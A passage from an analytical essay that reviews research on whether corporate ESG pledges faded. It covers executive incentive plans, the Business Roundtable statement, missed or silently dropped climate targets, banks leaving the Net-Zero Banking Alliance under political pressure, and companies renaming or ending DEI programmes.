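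Having large investors does not guarantee that anyone checks whether a company keeps its pledges. In the buyback study, companies with more institutional ownership carried out less of their plans, though the link weakened in some versions of the analysis. Westphal and Zajac suggested that these investors liked the formal signs of good governance and had so much money invested that they found it hard to sell.

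Xu, Liu and Bao (2025), in *Beyond the ESG Facade*, built an index of "lip service" from the text of Chinese companies' social responsibility reports between 2006 and 2022 and compared it with what the companies did. Companies with more lip service had lower market values, as did companies with a wide gap in Liu and colleagues' study. Coverage by the media and financial analysts reduced this penalty, though it should have increased it if attention worked by exposing hypocrites. Xu and colleagues think that scrutiny makes companies more careful about what they disclose. This is plausible, but they tested how attention changes the penalty for lip service, not whether it reduces lip service.

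These Chinese findings appear to conflict with the American ones, in which share prices rose after empty announcements. Both may be right, because Westphal and Zajac measured how investors responded to a new plan, mostly over a few days or weeks, while the Chinese researchers compared the overall value of companies with wide and narrow gaps. Badly run companies may also be both worth less and more inclined to exaggerate. In either case, a company has some reason to expect a quick reward for a promise.

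### The Business Roundtable signatories

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, a lobby group of American chief executives, published a *Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation*. Since 1997 the group had held that companies exist principally to serve their shareholders. The 181 chief executives who first signed the new statement promised to "deliver value" to employees, communities and others as well, but set no targets or dates.

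Raghunandan and Rajgopal tested whether the signatories were already treating these groups better than other companies did and, if not, whether they improved after signing. They compared 141 listed signatories with 3,961 other companies, weighted to resemble the signatories in size, profitability, debt and similar characteristics. They used 2018 as the year before the statement and 2020 as the year after, and counted federal penalties of more than $5,000.

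Signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely than similar companies to have broken a federal rule in a given year. The difference was 14.3 points for labour violations and 10.8 for environmental ones. These are large differences, given that 54% of the yearly records in the weighted sample contained any violation. Signatories also emitted more carbon per dollar of revenue. None of these gaps narrowed after 2019. Signatories' total emissions fell somewhat relative to their peers', but their emissions per dollar did not, so Raghunandan and Rajgopal attribute the fall to changes in output.

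The pandemic makes 2020 an unusual year for comparison, but the results held when Raghunandan and Rajgopal averaged 2017 with 2018 and 2020 with 2021. Two years is still a short time to reform a large company. The fines are a poor measure of how serious the violations were, because federal law keeps fines low. The median workplace-safety fine is below $10,000, and Raghunandan and Rajgopal think the real harm was probably much greater than the fines indicate. But signatories were no more likely than other companies to pay out in major labour lawsuits or to face sanctions from the financial regulator.

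Dammann and Lawrence (2024) studied the same statement and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, they argued that signing signals sincerity. Chief executives who sign and then behave badly risk public shaming, and that risk is greater for those who never meant to comply, so sincere executives should be more willing to sign. Consistent with this, signatories' companies had higher 2019 ESG scores from the data company Refinitiv than other companies did, including for their treatment of employees and for low emissions. Their scores for employees and communities then improved further. They were also slightly more likely to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

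Raghunandan and Rajgopal, like Dammann and Lawrence, found that Refinitiv rated the signatories highly. They saw this as a possible reason for signing, since a company with flattering ratings gains when investors look at ratings instead of its legal record. The two pairs of researchers disagree about what the ratings measure. On emissions, the signatories' ratings are better than average but their estimated carbon emissions are worse, which is a good reason to trust the violations and emissions data more than the ratings. Leaving Russia was a real and expensive action that supports Dammann and Lawrence's view, but the difference between signatories and other companies was slight, and the statement did not mention any such case.

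The most important result for the argument from ESG to AI is that the signatories' conduct was no better than their peers' when enthusiasm for ESG was rising, and did not get worse relative to them afterwards. Because the commitment had very little effect on conduct to begin with, someone who read the statement in 2019 and looked at the violations in 2021 might have wrongly concluded that it had faded within two years.

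Another 59 companies had signed by November 2022, and the 40 that Raghunandan and Rajgopal could study were no different from companies that never signed. With incentive plans, by contrast, the latecomers were less sincere. Forty companies are too few to show much, but it would be unwise to assume that the first companies to make a pledge are more sincere.

### Whether an empty pledge can become binding

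Some scholars think research on decoupling is too critical of corporate talk. Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013) that a company's statements about its ideals can help bring about the conduct they describe, even when practice lags well behind. If critics punished every difference between words and deeds, companies would promise only what they already do. Scholars of "recoupling" study how practice can later come to match a policy that began as a formality.

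There are sensible reasons to expect that even a token pledge will affect a company's practice. Once a promise is public, employees can quote it to their managers and campaigners can quote it to reporters. A company that appoints someone to a token post may find that the person takes the job seriously. Meyer and Rowan's theory is usually a source of pessimism, but they wrote that people who uphold an organisation's façade also commit themselves to "making things work out backstage", and that their good faith is not fraudulent. A promise of reform also gives critics something to use because, as Meyer and Rowan remarked, it casts doubt on present arrangements.

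The statistical evidence is mostly against the idea that companies eventually carry out pledges they first ignored. Incentive plans are a fair test because each was a formal policy that a company could have started using at any time. No company that initially left a plan unused later adopted it in practice, and leaving one plan unused made a company more likely to neglect the next. When a company announced a plan it did not use instead of changing its board, the promise relieved pressure that might have led to action. The Roundtable signatories did not improve either, except on ratings that may reflect disclosure.

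But in these cases hardly anyone inside the company was pushing for the promise. Chief executives have little reason to remind the board of an idle plan that would put their own pay at risk, and according to research that Raghunandan and Rajgopal cite, almost none of the Roundtable's chief executives asked their boards before signing. Aspirational talk is more likely to lead to action where employees care about the subject and can see whether the company is keeping its word. American companies' shift towards internal action after 2016 is consistent with that, although law, investors or the demands of the work could equally have caused it.

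The optimistic view therefore depends on someone remembering the promise and being able to hold the company to it. Rajgopal wrote in a Columbia Business School article that customers are the best remaining check until there is a way to enforce such commitments, citing the Nike boycotts as an example. Those boycotts worked because people outside the company knew what was happening in its suppliers' factories. Customers can't boycott a company over a broken promise if they have forgotten the promise or can't tell that the company broke it.

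## Climate targets that were met, missed or silently dropped

Many ESG promises are too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company kept them. Climate targets are easier to judge because most name an amount and a year. A company might promise, for example, to emit 20% less carbon dioxide in 2020 than in 2010, and report its emissions every year in between. So climate targets are a better test than most ESG pledges of whether ESG commitments faded, which is the argument's first premise.

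### Targets that ended in 2020

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed a large group of targets to their end date, using data from CDP, a non-profit that sends companies a yearly questionnaire about their emissions and targets. Companies tend to choose round years for their targets, so 2020 was the first year researchers could see how a large number had turned out.

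Climate accounting divides a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers what the company emits itself, such as from its boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 covers everything else in its supply chain and in the use of its products. Jiang and colleagues kept only targets for Scopes 1 and 2, which companies control most directly. Each target also had to cover most of the emissions in its scope and run for more than three years. This left 1,041 companies, whose Scope 1 emissions came to about 5% of the world total. The average target was a 24% cut.

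| Outcome | Companies | Share | What the company told CDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% | It had reached its target |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | In 2021, it reported that it had fallen short |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | It stopped reporting on the target before 2021 without having met it |

Several features of the study probably make companies look better than they were. A company with two targets counts as a success if it met one and the other disappeared. The sample excludes companies that stopped reporting to CDP, because Jiang and colleagues thought most had left for reasons such as mergers. Companies with 2020 targets also had better environmental records than others that reported to CDP. And each company judged whether it had met its own targets, although those that reported failure had cut their emissions by less than those that claimed success.

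### How many companies missed

The success rate depends on how we treat the 320 companies whose targets disappeared. If we leave them out, 633 of 721 companies succeeded, or 88%. If we include them and count only reported successes, the rate is 61%.

Jiang and colleagues checked the companies among the 320 that had absolute targets, which limit a company's total emissions. They compared the total each company had promised for 2020 with the total it reported for that year, and found that 63.2% would have missed their targets. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), this calculation covered 117 companies, so about 74 missed their targets and 43 reached them without reporting it.

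If the same rate held for all 320, about 202 of them missed their targets. Adding the 88 admitted failures gives about 290 companies, or 28% of the sample.

That estimate relies on 117 companies to represent 203 others that may be different. It leaves out intensity targets, which limit emissions per unit of output, because the researchers didn't have the output figures. A growing company can meet an intensity target while its total emissions rise, which suggests a lower miss rate among the 203. But the pandemic may have made intensity targets harder to meet than absolute ones. An airline that grounded half its fleet in 2020 could easily have met an absolute target, while its remaining planes flew with empty seats and burned more fuel per passenger.

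Between 16% and 35% of the whole sample missed their targets. The lower figure assumes that all 203 companies met theirs, and the higher that none did. Even in the worst case, nearly two-thirds of the companies, by their own account, met their targets.

Whether dropped targets are counted matters most in heavily polluting industries. Of the 28 energy companies in the study, 15 met their targets, two missed them and 11 silently dropped them. The success rate for energy companies was 88% among those that reported an outcome, the same as for the whole sample, but 54% among all 28.

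### Why targets disappeared

Some companies replaced a 2020 target with a later one, and others gave up. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives an example of each. Hyundai Motor told CDP in 2018 that it had aligned its target with the Paris climate agreement and the government's goals, and moved the end date to 2030 and 2050. Finnair had promised to cut its emissions intensity by 17% between 2013 and 2020 but was only about halfway there by 2019. The airline admitted in its sustainability report for that year that the target was out of reach, and it did not report the final result. Instead it set two new targets, to halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

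Finnair admitted it fairly candidly, so companies don't always hide it when a target disappears. But outsiders can't check most of the other cases. Shirley Lu, one of the researchers, told Columbia News Service that their agreement with CDP prevents them from naming the companies.

Companies whose targets disappeared were more likely than those that met theirs to have fallen behind in earlier years, yet on average they had cut emissions by about as much. Both can be true because the study's figure for cuts includes only those from deliberate steps, such as saving energy or switching to renewable power. A company can make substantial cuts this way and still miss an absolute target if its business grows quickly.

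Only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020, so Covid can't explain most of them. A general loss of interest in ESG can't either, because most of these companies stopped reporting on their targets before 2020, and American companies' talk of ESG did not peak until about 2023. Companies dropped these commitments while attention to ESG as a whole was still rising, which is a problem for the second premise, that commitments faded because attention to them fell.

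Press coverage of individual companies seems to have mattered a little. Targets disappeared at about 30% of the companies with more coverage on greenhouse gases and at 32% of those with less. The difference is small, and it may exist only because the press writes more about companies that are doing well.

Surprisingly, targets disappeared more often in countries that legally required companies to publish environmental information, at 256 of 750 companies (34%), compared with 64 of 291 (22%) elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest two explanations. Companies under closer scrutiny may find it less damaging to go silent than to report a failure, much as some firms leave the stock market to escape financial regulators. Or companies in countries without these laws may claim successes that would prove false if checked, in which case the real difference between the two groups is smaller than it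 looks.

According to a footnote in the 2023 version, the laws may not have required companies to report on their targets, which would help explain the puzzle. A company could then obey the law by publishing its emissions without mentioning its promise to reduce them. The two groups of countries also differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that disclosure laws cause targets to disappear.

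### What failure cost

Few people found out about the failures. Jiang and colleagues obtained sustainability reports from 78 of the 88 companies that failed to meet their targets. Only 26 of the reports acknowledged the failure, and only 16 did so in plain words such as "missed". Twelve companies issued press releases about their results, and all twelve had met their targets. News databases contained stories about three of the failures and none about the targets that disappeared.

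The three companies in the news for missing climate goals were FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear, and all three had acknowledged the failure themselves. The headlines about FedEx and Kraft Heinz mentioned the missed goals. Over the next ten days or so, their shares fell 4.2% and 5.8% relative to what the market would predict, and both companies faced shareholder proposals on climate the following year. Gildan's headline did not mention the failure, and its shares barely moved. Three companies are too few to prove anything, but the pattern is discouraging for honest managers, since the press covered only companies that had acknowledged their failure.

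Across all 88 companies, failing made no statistically significant difference to share prices, shareholder proposals, the tone of press coverage or environmental ratings. The researchers tested whether people were excusing companies because of Covid or the ambition of their targets, and neither explained the result. The only penalty they found was a lower score from the ratings firm MSCI for companies that had missed easy targets. With so few failures in the sample, small penalties could have gone undetected, but a large and general one would probably have shown up.

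Companies did gain modestly from announcing climate targets. In the 2023 version, the long-term tone of environmental press coverage improved by 1.3% after an announcement, and environmental scores from two ratings firms rose by 2.1% and 3.9%. Share prices did not respond, although they had risen when companies announced executive incentive plans.

This supports part of the second premise, that dropping ESG commitments did companies little harm. It also gives companies a reason to make promises they don't expect to keep, and some may have noticed. Jiang and colleagues found that companies that set their first targets later tended to have worse environmental records than those that set them early. This fits the idea that the later companies had seen how little harm came from missing a target, but it could also mean that the cleanest companies went first.

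When companies don't disclose a missed target, others also can't learn from the failure. When FedEx explained that it couldn't get enough low-carbon aviation fuel, trade journalists began writing about the shortage. Even specialist reporters make mistakes, though. Trellis' *The consequences of missing emissions targets?* reverses the study's results, saying that 88 companies met their targets and 633 failed.

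### Companies that still have targets

The 2020 targets came due before the political attacks on ESG peaked, so they don't show how companies acted under that pressure. More recent surveys cover that period, and most found that companies kept their targets.

*Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026), a report for the American business research group The Conference Board, found that 84% of the very large companies in the S&P 500 index disclosed a climate target in 2025. In the Russell 3000, which includes many smaller companies, the share was 34% and had been largely flat since 2022.

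Among S&P 500 companies with a Scope 1 target, 58% reported that their Scope 1 emissions were flat or rising between 2021 and 2025. The figure was 62% for Scope 3 and 40% for Scope 2, where companies can make progress by buying renewable electricity. Jones cautions that these figures don't prove that any company will miss its target. Some companies may have made large cuts before 2021, and for others, emissions that year were unusually low because business had not yet recovered from the pandemic. Still, only 24% of sustainability executives polled by The Conference Board were confident about most of their company's goals.

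The accounting and consulting firm PwC reported more positive results in its *Third Annual State of Decarbonization Report* (2026). It found that 82% of companies had maintained or raised their climate ambitions over the previous year, while 18% had lowered them. Those that raised them made up 23% of all companies.

PwC studied 3,547 companies that disclose climate information, so a company that stops disclosing drops out of the sample instead of counting as a retreat. PwC also left out financial firms, though banks have been among the most visible companies to weaken their climate commitments. PwC sells sustainability advice, so it has an interest in reporting that climate work continues.

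The trend is also weaker than the headline number. ESG Today's *82% of Companies Maintaining or Accelerating Climate Goals* reports that 36% of companies had raised their ambitions the year before and 16% had lowered them. The share lowering them rose only slightly, to 18%, but far fewer companies raised them. Part of that drop may come from a change in the sample, since the previous year's included financial firms. If a different 18% of companies lowered their ambitions each year, more than half would have done so within three years, but the survey doesn't show whether the same companies keep retreating.

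The two reports agree more on emissions than their tone suggests. PwC judged that 69% of companies were on track for Scopes 1 and 2 combined, but only 46% for Scope 1 alone, which made up more than 80% of the emissions in the two scopes. The other 54% were behind schedule, close to Jones's figure of 58% for companies with flat or rising emissions. The samples and measures differ, but both reports suggest that roughly half of large companies are struggling to reduce their direct emissions.

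Net zero targets, under which a company promises to remove as much greenhouse gas as it still emits, have also lasted. Straub, Smit and colleagues (2025), in *Net Zero Stocktake 2025*, counted them for Net Zero Tracker, a research project run by Oxford University and three other groups. Of the 1,987 large listed companies they followed, 1,245 had such a target in September 2025, up from 417 in December 2020. Even in the United States, the number rose from 279 to 304 in a year.

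Net Zero Tracker reports in *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026) that the setting of new targets has stalled, while 92% of the governments and companies it follows kept the same or a similar target status. The share of listed companies with a net zero target was 64%, about the same as in 2025, according to EHS Today's *Net Zero Commitments Continue* (2026).

If "faded" means that companies deleted their pledges, these figures are strong evidence against the first premise, at least for climate. But a company can easily leave a 2050 target in place in 2026, because no one can yet show that it has missed the target, and most of today's executives will have retired before it falls due. What the company does before then depends on its plans, and few companies have good ones. Straub and colleagues found that only 90 of the 1,245 company targets (7%) met their minimum requirements, which include nearer-term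 goals, coverage of all emissions and regular progress reports. That was twice as many as a year earlier.

### How companies change targets without much notice

A count of targets can also miss changes to their terms. Helen Tatlow, who runs Net Zero Tracker's database, describes six such changes in *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target* (2026).

| Company | What changed | Where the company or press reported it |
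|---|---|---|
| Shell | Dropped a 2035 target to cut carbon intensity by 45%; changed its 2030 target from 20% to 15–20% | Small print on page 49 of a report |
| Tractor Supply | Dropped all its climate targets | Fifth item in a list in a news report |
| UBS | Moved a target from 2025 to 2035 | Page 44 of a report |
| Wells Fargo | Dropped its Scope 3 targets | A drop-down section of a web page |
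| HSBC | Moved its net zero date from 2030 to 2050; now aims for a 40% cut by 2030 in its operations, travel and supply chain | A web page |
| Volvo | Lowered its 2030 target from a 75% cut to 65–75% | A press release |

Companies described several of these changes in bland words such as "replaced", "revisited" and "adjustment". A reader would often have to compare two years' reports line by line to see what had changed. Some cases are less serious than others. Shell printed its old targets beside the new ones. Volvo announced its change in a press release, so the complaint against it is mainly about its choice of words.

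The list also includes Volvo, a vehicle maker, and Tractor Supply, a retailer. That casts doubt on a claim by John Lang, who leads Net Zero Tracker, in a 2025 summary from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government that backtracking was "confined to fossil fuels and their financiers". Trellis' *It's time we all come to grips with today's emissions-reduction reality* gives two more examples. PepsiCo weakened its 2030 goals in 2025 and moved its net zero date from 2040 to 2050, and Intel quietly dropped a key commitment on supply-chain emissions.

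### Three kinds of change

Not every change to a target is a retreat. Jones distinguishes three kinds:

- A technical recalibration corrects the baseline, the method or the boundaries of what the company counts, and keeps the ambition the same.
- A feasibility reset changes the date, scope or size of the target because the original assumptions no longer hold.
- A strategic retreat lowers or removes the target without a credible plan to replace it.

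Suppose Norvane Mutual, the invented insurer, emits 10,000 tonnes a year and promises to halve that by 2030. It then discovers that it forgot to count a regional office, so its starting point was 12,000 tonnes. If it changes the goal from 5,000 to 6,000 tonnes, it has made a technical recalibration, because it is still promising to halve its emissions. If the electricity grid can't supply its new heating systems until 2032, and Norvane moves the deadline to 2033 and sets aside money for the work, it has made a feasibility reset. If it deletes the target and says that it "remains committed to efficiency", it has made a strategic retreat.

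Of the real cases, Tractor Supply's is clearly a strategic retreat, and Wells Fargo's appears to be one for Scope 3. The new dates at UBS and HSBC could be either resets or retreats. HSBC has promised a 40% cut by 2030, so outsiders can at least check its progress before 2050. To classify the changes properly, we would need to know why the old targets became unrealistic and whether the banks had budgeted for the new ones.

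Many resets are probably honest. Alison Taylor, a business-school professor at New York University, told Trellis that the usual advice when companies set their first net zero targets was to aim too high, even without a clear way to get there. Many companies also set those targets expecting the rest of the economy to decarbonise much faster than it has. When The Conference Board asked sustainability executives what was likely to make their companies adjust or delay a target, 55% chose cost and competition for capital, 45% changing regulations and 37% the state of technology. Some of the competition for capital now comes from AI. Jones notes that Google's electricity demand rose by 37% in 2025 as it built more data centres.

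These are mostly reasons why targets became harder or more expensive to meet, and a company could face all of them even if public attention to climate had not fallen. But executives may prefer blaming cost to admitting that nobody was asking about the target any more. They also have an incentive to present a retreat as a reset because, Jones warns, an open retreat carries the greatest reputational and legal risk.

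## Open retreat from ESG under political and legal attack

In the United States, keeping an ESG commitment can be legally risky too. *ESG Shifting Tides* (Viney, McCarthy and Chapman) reports that more than 20 states have passed anti-ESG laws, which stop state pension funds from using managers who put ESG ahead of financial returns. State attorneys general have investigated banks and sued fund managers over their climate pledges, and the second Trump administration has campaigned against corporate diversity programmes. Companies have since dropped many of the commitments that came under attack. The second premise of the argument from ESG to AI attributes the retreat to a different cause, a fall in attention. For much of the retreat, we know the dates well enough to tell the two causes apart.

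### When companies stopped talking about ESG

In quarterly earnings calls with investors, 155 S&P 500 companies mentioned "ESG" for the last quarter of 2021, and 29 did two years later (Butters, 2024, *Lowest Number of S&P 500 Companies Citing "ESG" on Earnings Calls*). The drop was smaller in a wider search that included terms such as "sustainability" and "net-zero". Lazzaro (2025), writing for S&P Global, reports that 400 companies used at least one of these terms in the second quarter of 2021 and 133 in the last quarter of 2024. That is a fall of two-thirds, compared with four-fifths for "ESG" alone, so some companies probably stopped saying "ESG" but kept discussing the subject.

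Companies' written documents changed later. Viney and colleagues counted the word "sustainability" in proxy statements, which companies send to shareholders before the annual meeting. Its use rose every year from 2010 to 2024, then dipped in 2025 but stayed above the 2023 level. Among 50 large companies that filed early in 2026, use of the word fell below the 2022 level.

Such counts can understate a company's retreat. The retailer Target mentioned ESG 62 times in its 2023 proxy statement, twice in 2024 and not at all in 2025. Its mentions of "sustainability" fell only from 70 in 2023 to 65 in 2025, but most of the 65 were in the name of a board committee. By 2025, Target had removed its sustainability strategy from the statement and redefined the committee's job as overseeing "resiliency".

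Viney and colleagues blame hostile laws and regulators for the decline in both ESG talk and ESG investment. Their explanation fits the later years better than the earlier ones. They say investors began leaving ESG funds in mid-2022 because rising interest rates hurt the funds' technology shares, and that the political attacks followed. ESG talk on earnings calls was already falling by then. Boredom, poor returns and early pressure from a few states could each have started the decline.

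Excitement about AI can't have started the decline, which began months before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. But AI has since taken up time on earnings calls. Butters (2026), in *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing "AI"*, counted 337 companies that mentioned it on their calls for the first quarter of 2026.

By 2023, politics was clearly one reason for the silence. Larry Fink, chief executive of the fund manager BlackRock and long a champion of ESG, said he would stop using the "weaponised" term (The Irish Times, 2023).

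### The end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The banks' retreat is easier to date. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021 with UN backing and was the most prominent group in the Glasgow alliance, GFANZ. Its members made the GFANZ pledge of net zero by 2050 and also promised to set 2030 targets for the most polluting sectors. At its peak the alliance had nearly 150 members, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

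Texas Senate Bill 13 bars the state's public bodies from contracting with companies that boycott the oil and gas industries. In October 2023, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton began reviewing whether membership in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA) made a bank a boycotter. Banks that failed the review could have lost their work on Texas municipal bonds, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Banks Cleared by Texas AG After Leaving NZBA* (2025). The table shows the legal and political threats alongside the departures, most of which ESG Dive (2025) lists.

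| Date | Threat | Retreat |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Texas opens its review of the banks | |
| November 2024 | Donald Trump wins the presidential election; Texas and ten other states sue the fund managers BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard | |
| December 2024 to early January 2025 | | Six large American banks leave the banking alliance |
| January 2025 | | Canada's six largest banks leave; BlackRock quits the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, which suspends its work |
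| April 2025 | | The banking alliance loosens its temperature rule |
| Summer 2025 | A federal judge accepts the legal theory behind the case against the fund managers | HSBC, Barclays and UBS leave the banking alliance |
| October 2025 | | The banking alliance closes; the asset managers' initiative drops its 2050 net zero requirement |
| February 2026 | Vanguard settles with the states | Vanguard agrees to stay out of climate investor groups |

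The six American banks stayed for more than a year after Texas opened its review, then left within about two months of Trump's election. The threat seems to have become much more serious once the people making it had an ally in the White House. Paxton took credit for Wells Fargo's exit on the day it became public, according to Rives (2024), and dropped the reviews of the other banks after they left.

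Leaving did not satisfy the eighteen states, including Texas, that were also investigating whether the six banks' net zero policies broke antitrust or consumer-protection law. In early 2025, Wells Fargo dropped its 2030 and 2050 targets for the emissions it finances, and the states closed their investigation of it. They kept investigating the other five banks because only Wells Fargo had publicly ended its goals, according to the Arkansas Attorney General's *Attorney General Griffin Announces End of Investigation after Wells Fargo & Company*.

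The Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* noted that the other five still had their targets at that point. They had given up the membership that endangered their business in Texas but kept the targets, although dropping them might have ended the investigation. This suggests that the targets had some value to them. Keeping them may also have been easy, since the Sierra Club judged the targets too weak to meet global climate goals.

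Banks elsewhere did much the same at first. OGN News' *Global banks' net-zero commitments weakening under political pressure* (2025) reported that those that left in the summer of 2025 said they were keeping their 2050 goals, and Singapore Law Watch (2025) reported that Singapore's banks were pressing on with their plans. But the TPI Centre, which assesses 36 large banks, found in *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises* that some had weakened their pledges by replacing words such as "target" with "ambition" or "aspiration". By October 2026 leading banks were scaling back, and in some cases withdrawing, their net zero commitments, according to Sustainability Online's *Banks scaling back net-zero and climate commitments* (2026).

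Threats only partly explain what happened to the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. The Daily Climate's *Banks revise climate goals as shift toward net-zero stalls globally* reports that members were frustrated by slow technology and weak government policy when they voted to replace the alliance's strict 1.5°C rule with "well below 2°C". About 120 banks were still members when the alliance closed, according to Trellis' *Net Zero Banking Alliance folds, marking a new phase for climate finance* (2025). Most members had therefore stayed, but without the biggest American banks they voted to turn the alliance into a set of published guidelines.

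The fund managers faced a more direct legal threat, as the states accused them of colluding to restrict the supply of coal. Vanguard settled for $29.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, and its American businesses may not join groups with climate-focused investment aims, according to ESG Dive. It also promised not to use the threat of selling shares to change how companies behave, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026). Vanguard would have to break the settlement to resume these activities, so its retreat is harder to reverse than that of a company that lost interest in a pledge. BlackRock and State Street continued to fight the case.

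### Diversity programmes that companies renamed or ended

Diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes are meant to help a company recruit, keep and promote people from groups it has tended to overlook. Morrison (2026), in *DEI Disclosure Trends Continue to Evolve*, reports what the law firm Orrick found about diversity disclosures in the annual reports that American companies must file with the financial regulator. In 2024, 97% of S&P 500 companies disclosed something about diversity, and 90% used "DEI" or a similar term. In the first four months of 2026, 55% disclosed something and only 8% used such a term.

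More companies went silent on diversity than renamed it. By 2026, roughly 45% of companies had nothing on the subject in their annual reports, 33% covered it only in other words, such as "inclusion" or "culture", and 22% still used the word "diversity" (40% of those that still covered the subject).

A company can stop reporting on a programme and still run it. *DEI in Transition*, a study by The Conference Board, compared the 2024 and 2025 annual reports of 81 very large companies. It found that half had materially changed what they wrote about DEI, but only 16% had removed the section on it and 10% had stopped mentioning DEI councils or task forces, which may still exist.

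Changes to executive pay are better evidence than changes in vocabulary, because bonuses affect managers' incentives. The share of S&P 500 companies that disclosed a link between executive pay and DEI goals fell from 68% in 2024 to 35.3% in 2025, according to HR Dive (2025). More companies linked pay to broader goals such as employee engagement instead. Andrew Jones of The Conference Board told HR Dive that the change in disclosure did not mean companies were abandoning DEI. His reading is fair for the new vocabulary but harder to reconcile with the pay figures, which suggest that many companies stopped paying executives for DEI results.

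Outsiders will find this hard to settle because companies are also publishing less data. The share of S&P 500 companies that disclosed how many women sat on their boards fell from 91% to 60% in a year, according to Axios' *How many women on the board?* (2025).

### Telling greenhushing from abandonment

Greenhushing means keeping up ESG work while saying less about it. Judging only by companies' voluntary announcements, it looks much like abandonment, so we need evidence that companies have less choice about, such as compulsory filings, budgets and measured emissions.

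The consulting firm Teneo found that 87% of leading American companies that published a sustainability report in 2025 did so again in 2026, and the average length held steady at 69 pages. But only 32% issued a press release about it, down from 62%, according to Sustainability Online's *Top US companies maintain sustainability reporting despite regulatory and political shifts* (2026). For the companies that kept publishing, giving their reports less publicity is a clear example of greenhushing.

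*The State of Corporate Sustainability Disclosure 2026* (Delmas, Arzumanov and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of S&P 500 companies publishing a sustainability report fell by 6.8 percentage points in 2025, the first fall in four years of tracking. Delmas and colleagues warn against treating every gap in disclosure as a retreat. For example, Ingka Group, which runs most IKEA stores, left out much of its supply-chain emissions data because its main supplier was rebuilding its systems to meet European rules. Ingka explained the gap and called it temporary, which few companies do.

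Compulsory filings suggest that companies continued their climate work for at least a while. Serafeim and Lu (2026) found that 49.6% of listed American companies in climate-relevant industries reported working on climate solutions, such as solar projects, in 2023, up from 45% in 2022. Mentions of ESG on earnings calls fell steeply over the same period. But these data end before the heaviest attacks on ESG.

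The evidence for the years since comes mostly from surveys. In Braun (2025), *It's not just DEI*, about 80% of 125 sustainability executives said they were adjusting their ESG policies to reduce legal and political risk, but only 6% were making significant changes. BSR and GlobeScan's *State of Sustainable Business 2026* (2026) surveyed 124 sustainability professionals at companies with revenues of at least $1 billion. More than 60% said their companies did more than they talked about, but 34% said the sustainability budget had shrunk since 2025, and only 15% said it had grown.

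Both surveys miss the worst cases, because a company that closes its sustainability department has nobody left to answer the questions. *The Risk Math on Corporate Sustainability Just Flipped* (Winston, 2026) says that some big brands closed their departments in 2026, after a period in which companies had kept quiet but continued most of the work. Such greenhushing may lead to abandonment, since a manager who can't mention a programme in public will probably find it harder to defend its budget.

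### Shallow commitments or frightened companies

The economist Diane Coyle welcomed the retreat in *Good Riddance to Corporate Social Responsibility* (2026). Coyle argues that ESG efforts "were never going to work" because companies had to pretend to pursue the common good instead of profit. Starbucks, for instance, introduced a lid that needed no straw but contained more plastic than the old one. Coyle accepts that pressure from Trump caused part of the retreat, and that chief executives probably gave in whatever they believed. But companies dropped ESG reporting so quickly that Coyle suspects much of it was greenwashing.

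Coyle claims that voluntary efforts can't solve problems such as climate change, which could be true even if every company sincerely kept its word. Coyle also claims that many companies were insincere, but the speed of the retreat is weak evidence for this. If membership of a climate alliance put $30 million of bond fees at risk, a bank that valued membership at $10 million a year would leave just as quickly as one that valued it at nothing.

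Companies that faced similar threats responded differently, which suggests that threats alone did not decide what they did. Wells Fargo dropped its targets while five other banks kept theirs. Vanguard settled while its two co-defendants kept fighting. Winston notes that Costco continued its diversity efforts in public when most large companies went quiet.

Companies' filings also show how closely they were following legal advice. In 2025, the word "sustainability" became rarer in proxy statements, where using it could get companies into trouble, but more common in the part of the annual report that lists risks to the business. Investors who lose money may sue if a company left out a risk it knew about.

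Winston, who wants companies to do more, thinks they complied more than they needed to, because many of the threats led to little and the fines were fairly small. The threats were real, but if Winston is right, a company that gave up a pledge to avoid a modest and uncertain penalty can't have valued it very highly. Coyle's view fits those companies well, but it is a weaker fit for the banks that kept their targets during an investigation.

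### Backlash and boredom

A company that nobody is watching has no reason to rewrite its pledge, so it can leave the pledge on its website and do less of the work, much as Chinese companies did less about ESG relative to what they reported when their investors were distracted. A company under attack will want to remove the words its opponents can quote, but may keep any work that is useful or hard to see from outside. The American banks that left the alliance but kept their targets look much more like companies under attack, as do the companies that still publish sustainability reports but without a press release.

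A retreat caused by political backlash should also be largest where the attackers have power, while one caused by fading interest should vary less by region. In BSR and GlobeScan's survey, 57% of respondents in North America named DEI among the commitments most at risk, compared with 33% in Europe. Similarly, the American banks left first, then the Canadian banks and then the European ones.

Duncan Meisel, who runs a climate campaign group, points out in *The Era of Climate Hushing is Coming to an End* (2026) that polls showed concern about climate change near a record high while companies were going quiet about it. The polls suggest that people hadn't stopped caring, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because people can keep supporting a cause after they stop thinking about it much, as they did with pollution in the 1970s.

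A better test of whether fear kept companies quiet is under way. In November 2026 Democrats won the governorship and the attorney general's office in Texas, along with control of several other states. If fear was the reason, some companies should start talking again and restore budgets in 2027, even without a new climate scandal to revive public interest. Winston thinks this could happen, though perhaps quietly. If companies stay silent, boredom or shallow commitment will look like a more likely explanation, although fear could still play a part because Trump will still be president and the case against BlackRock and State Street may still be running.

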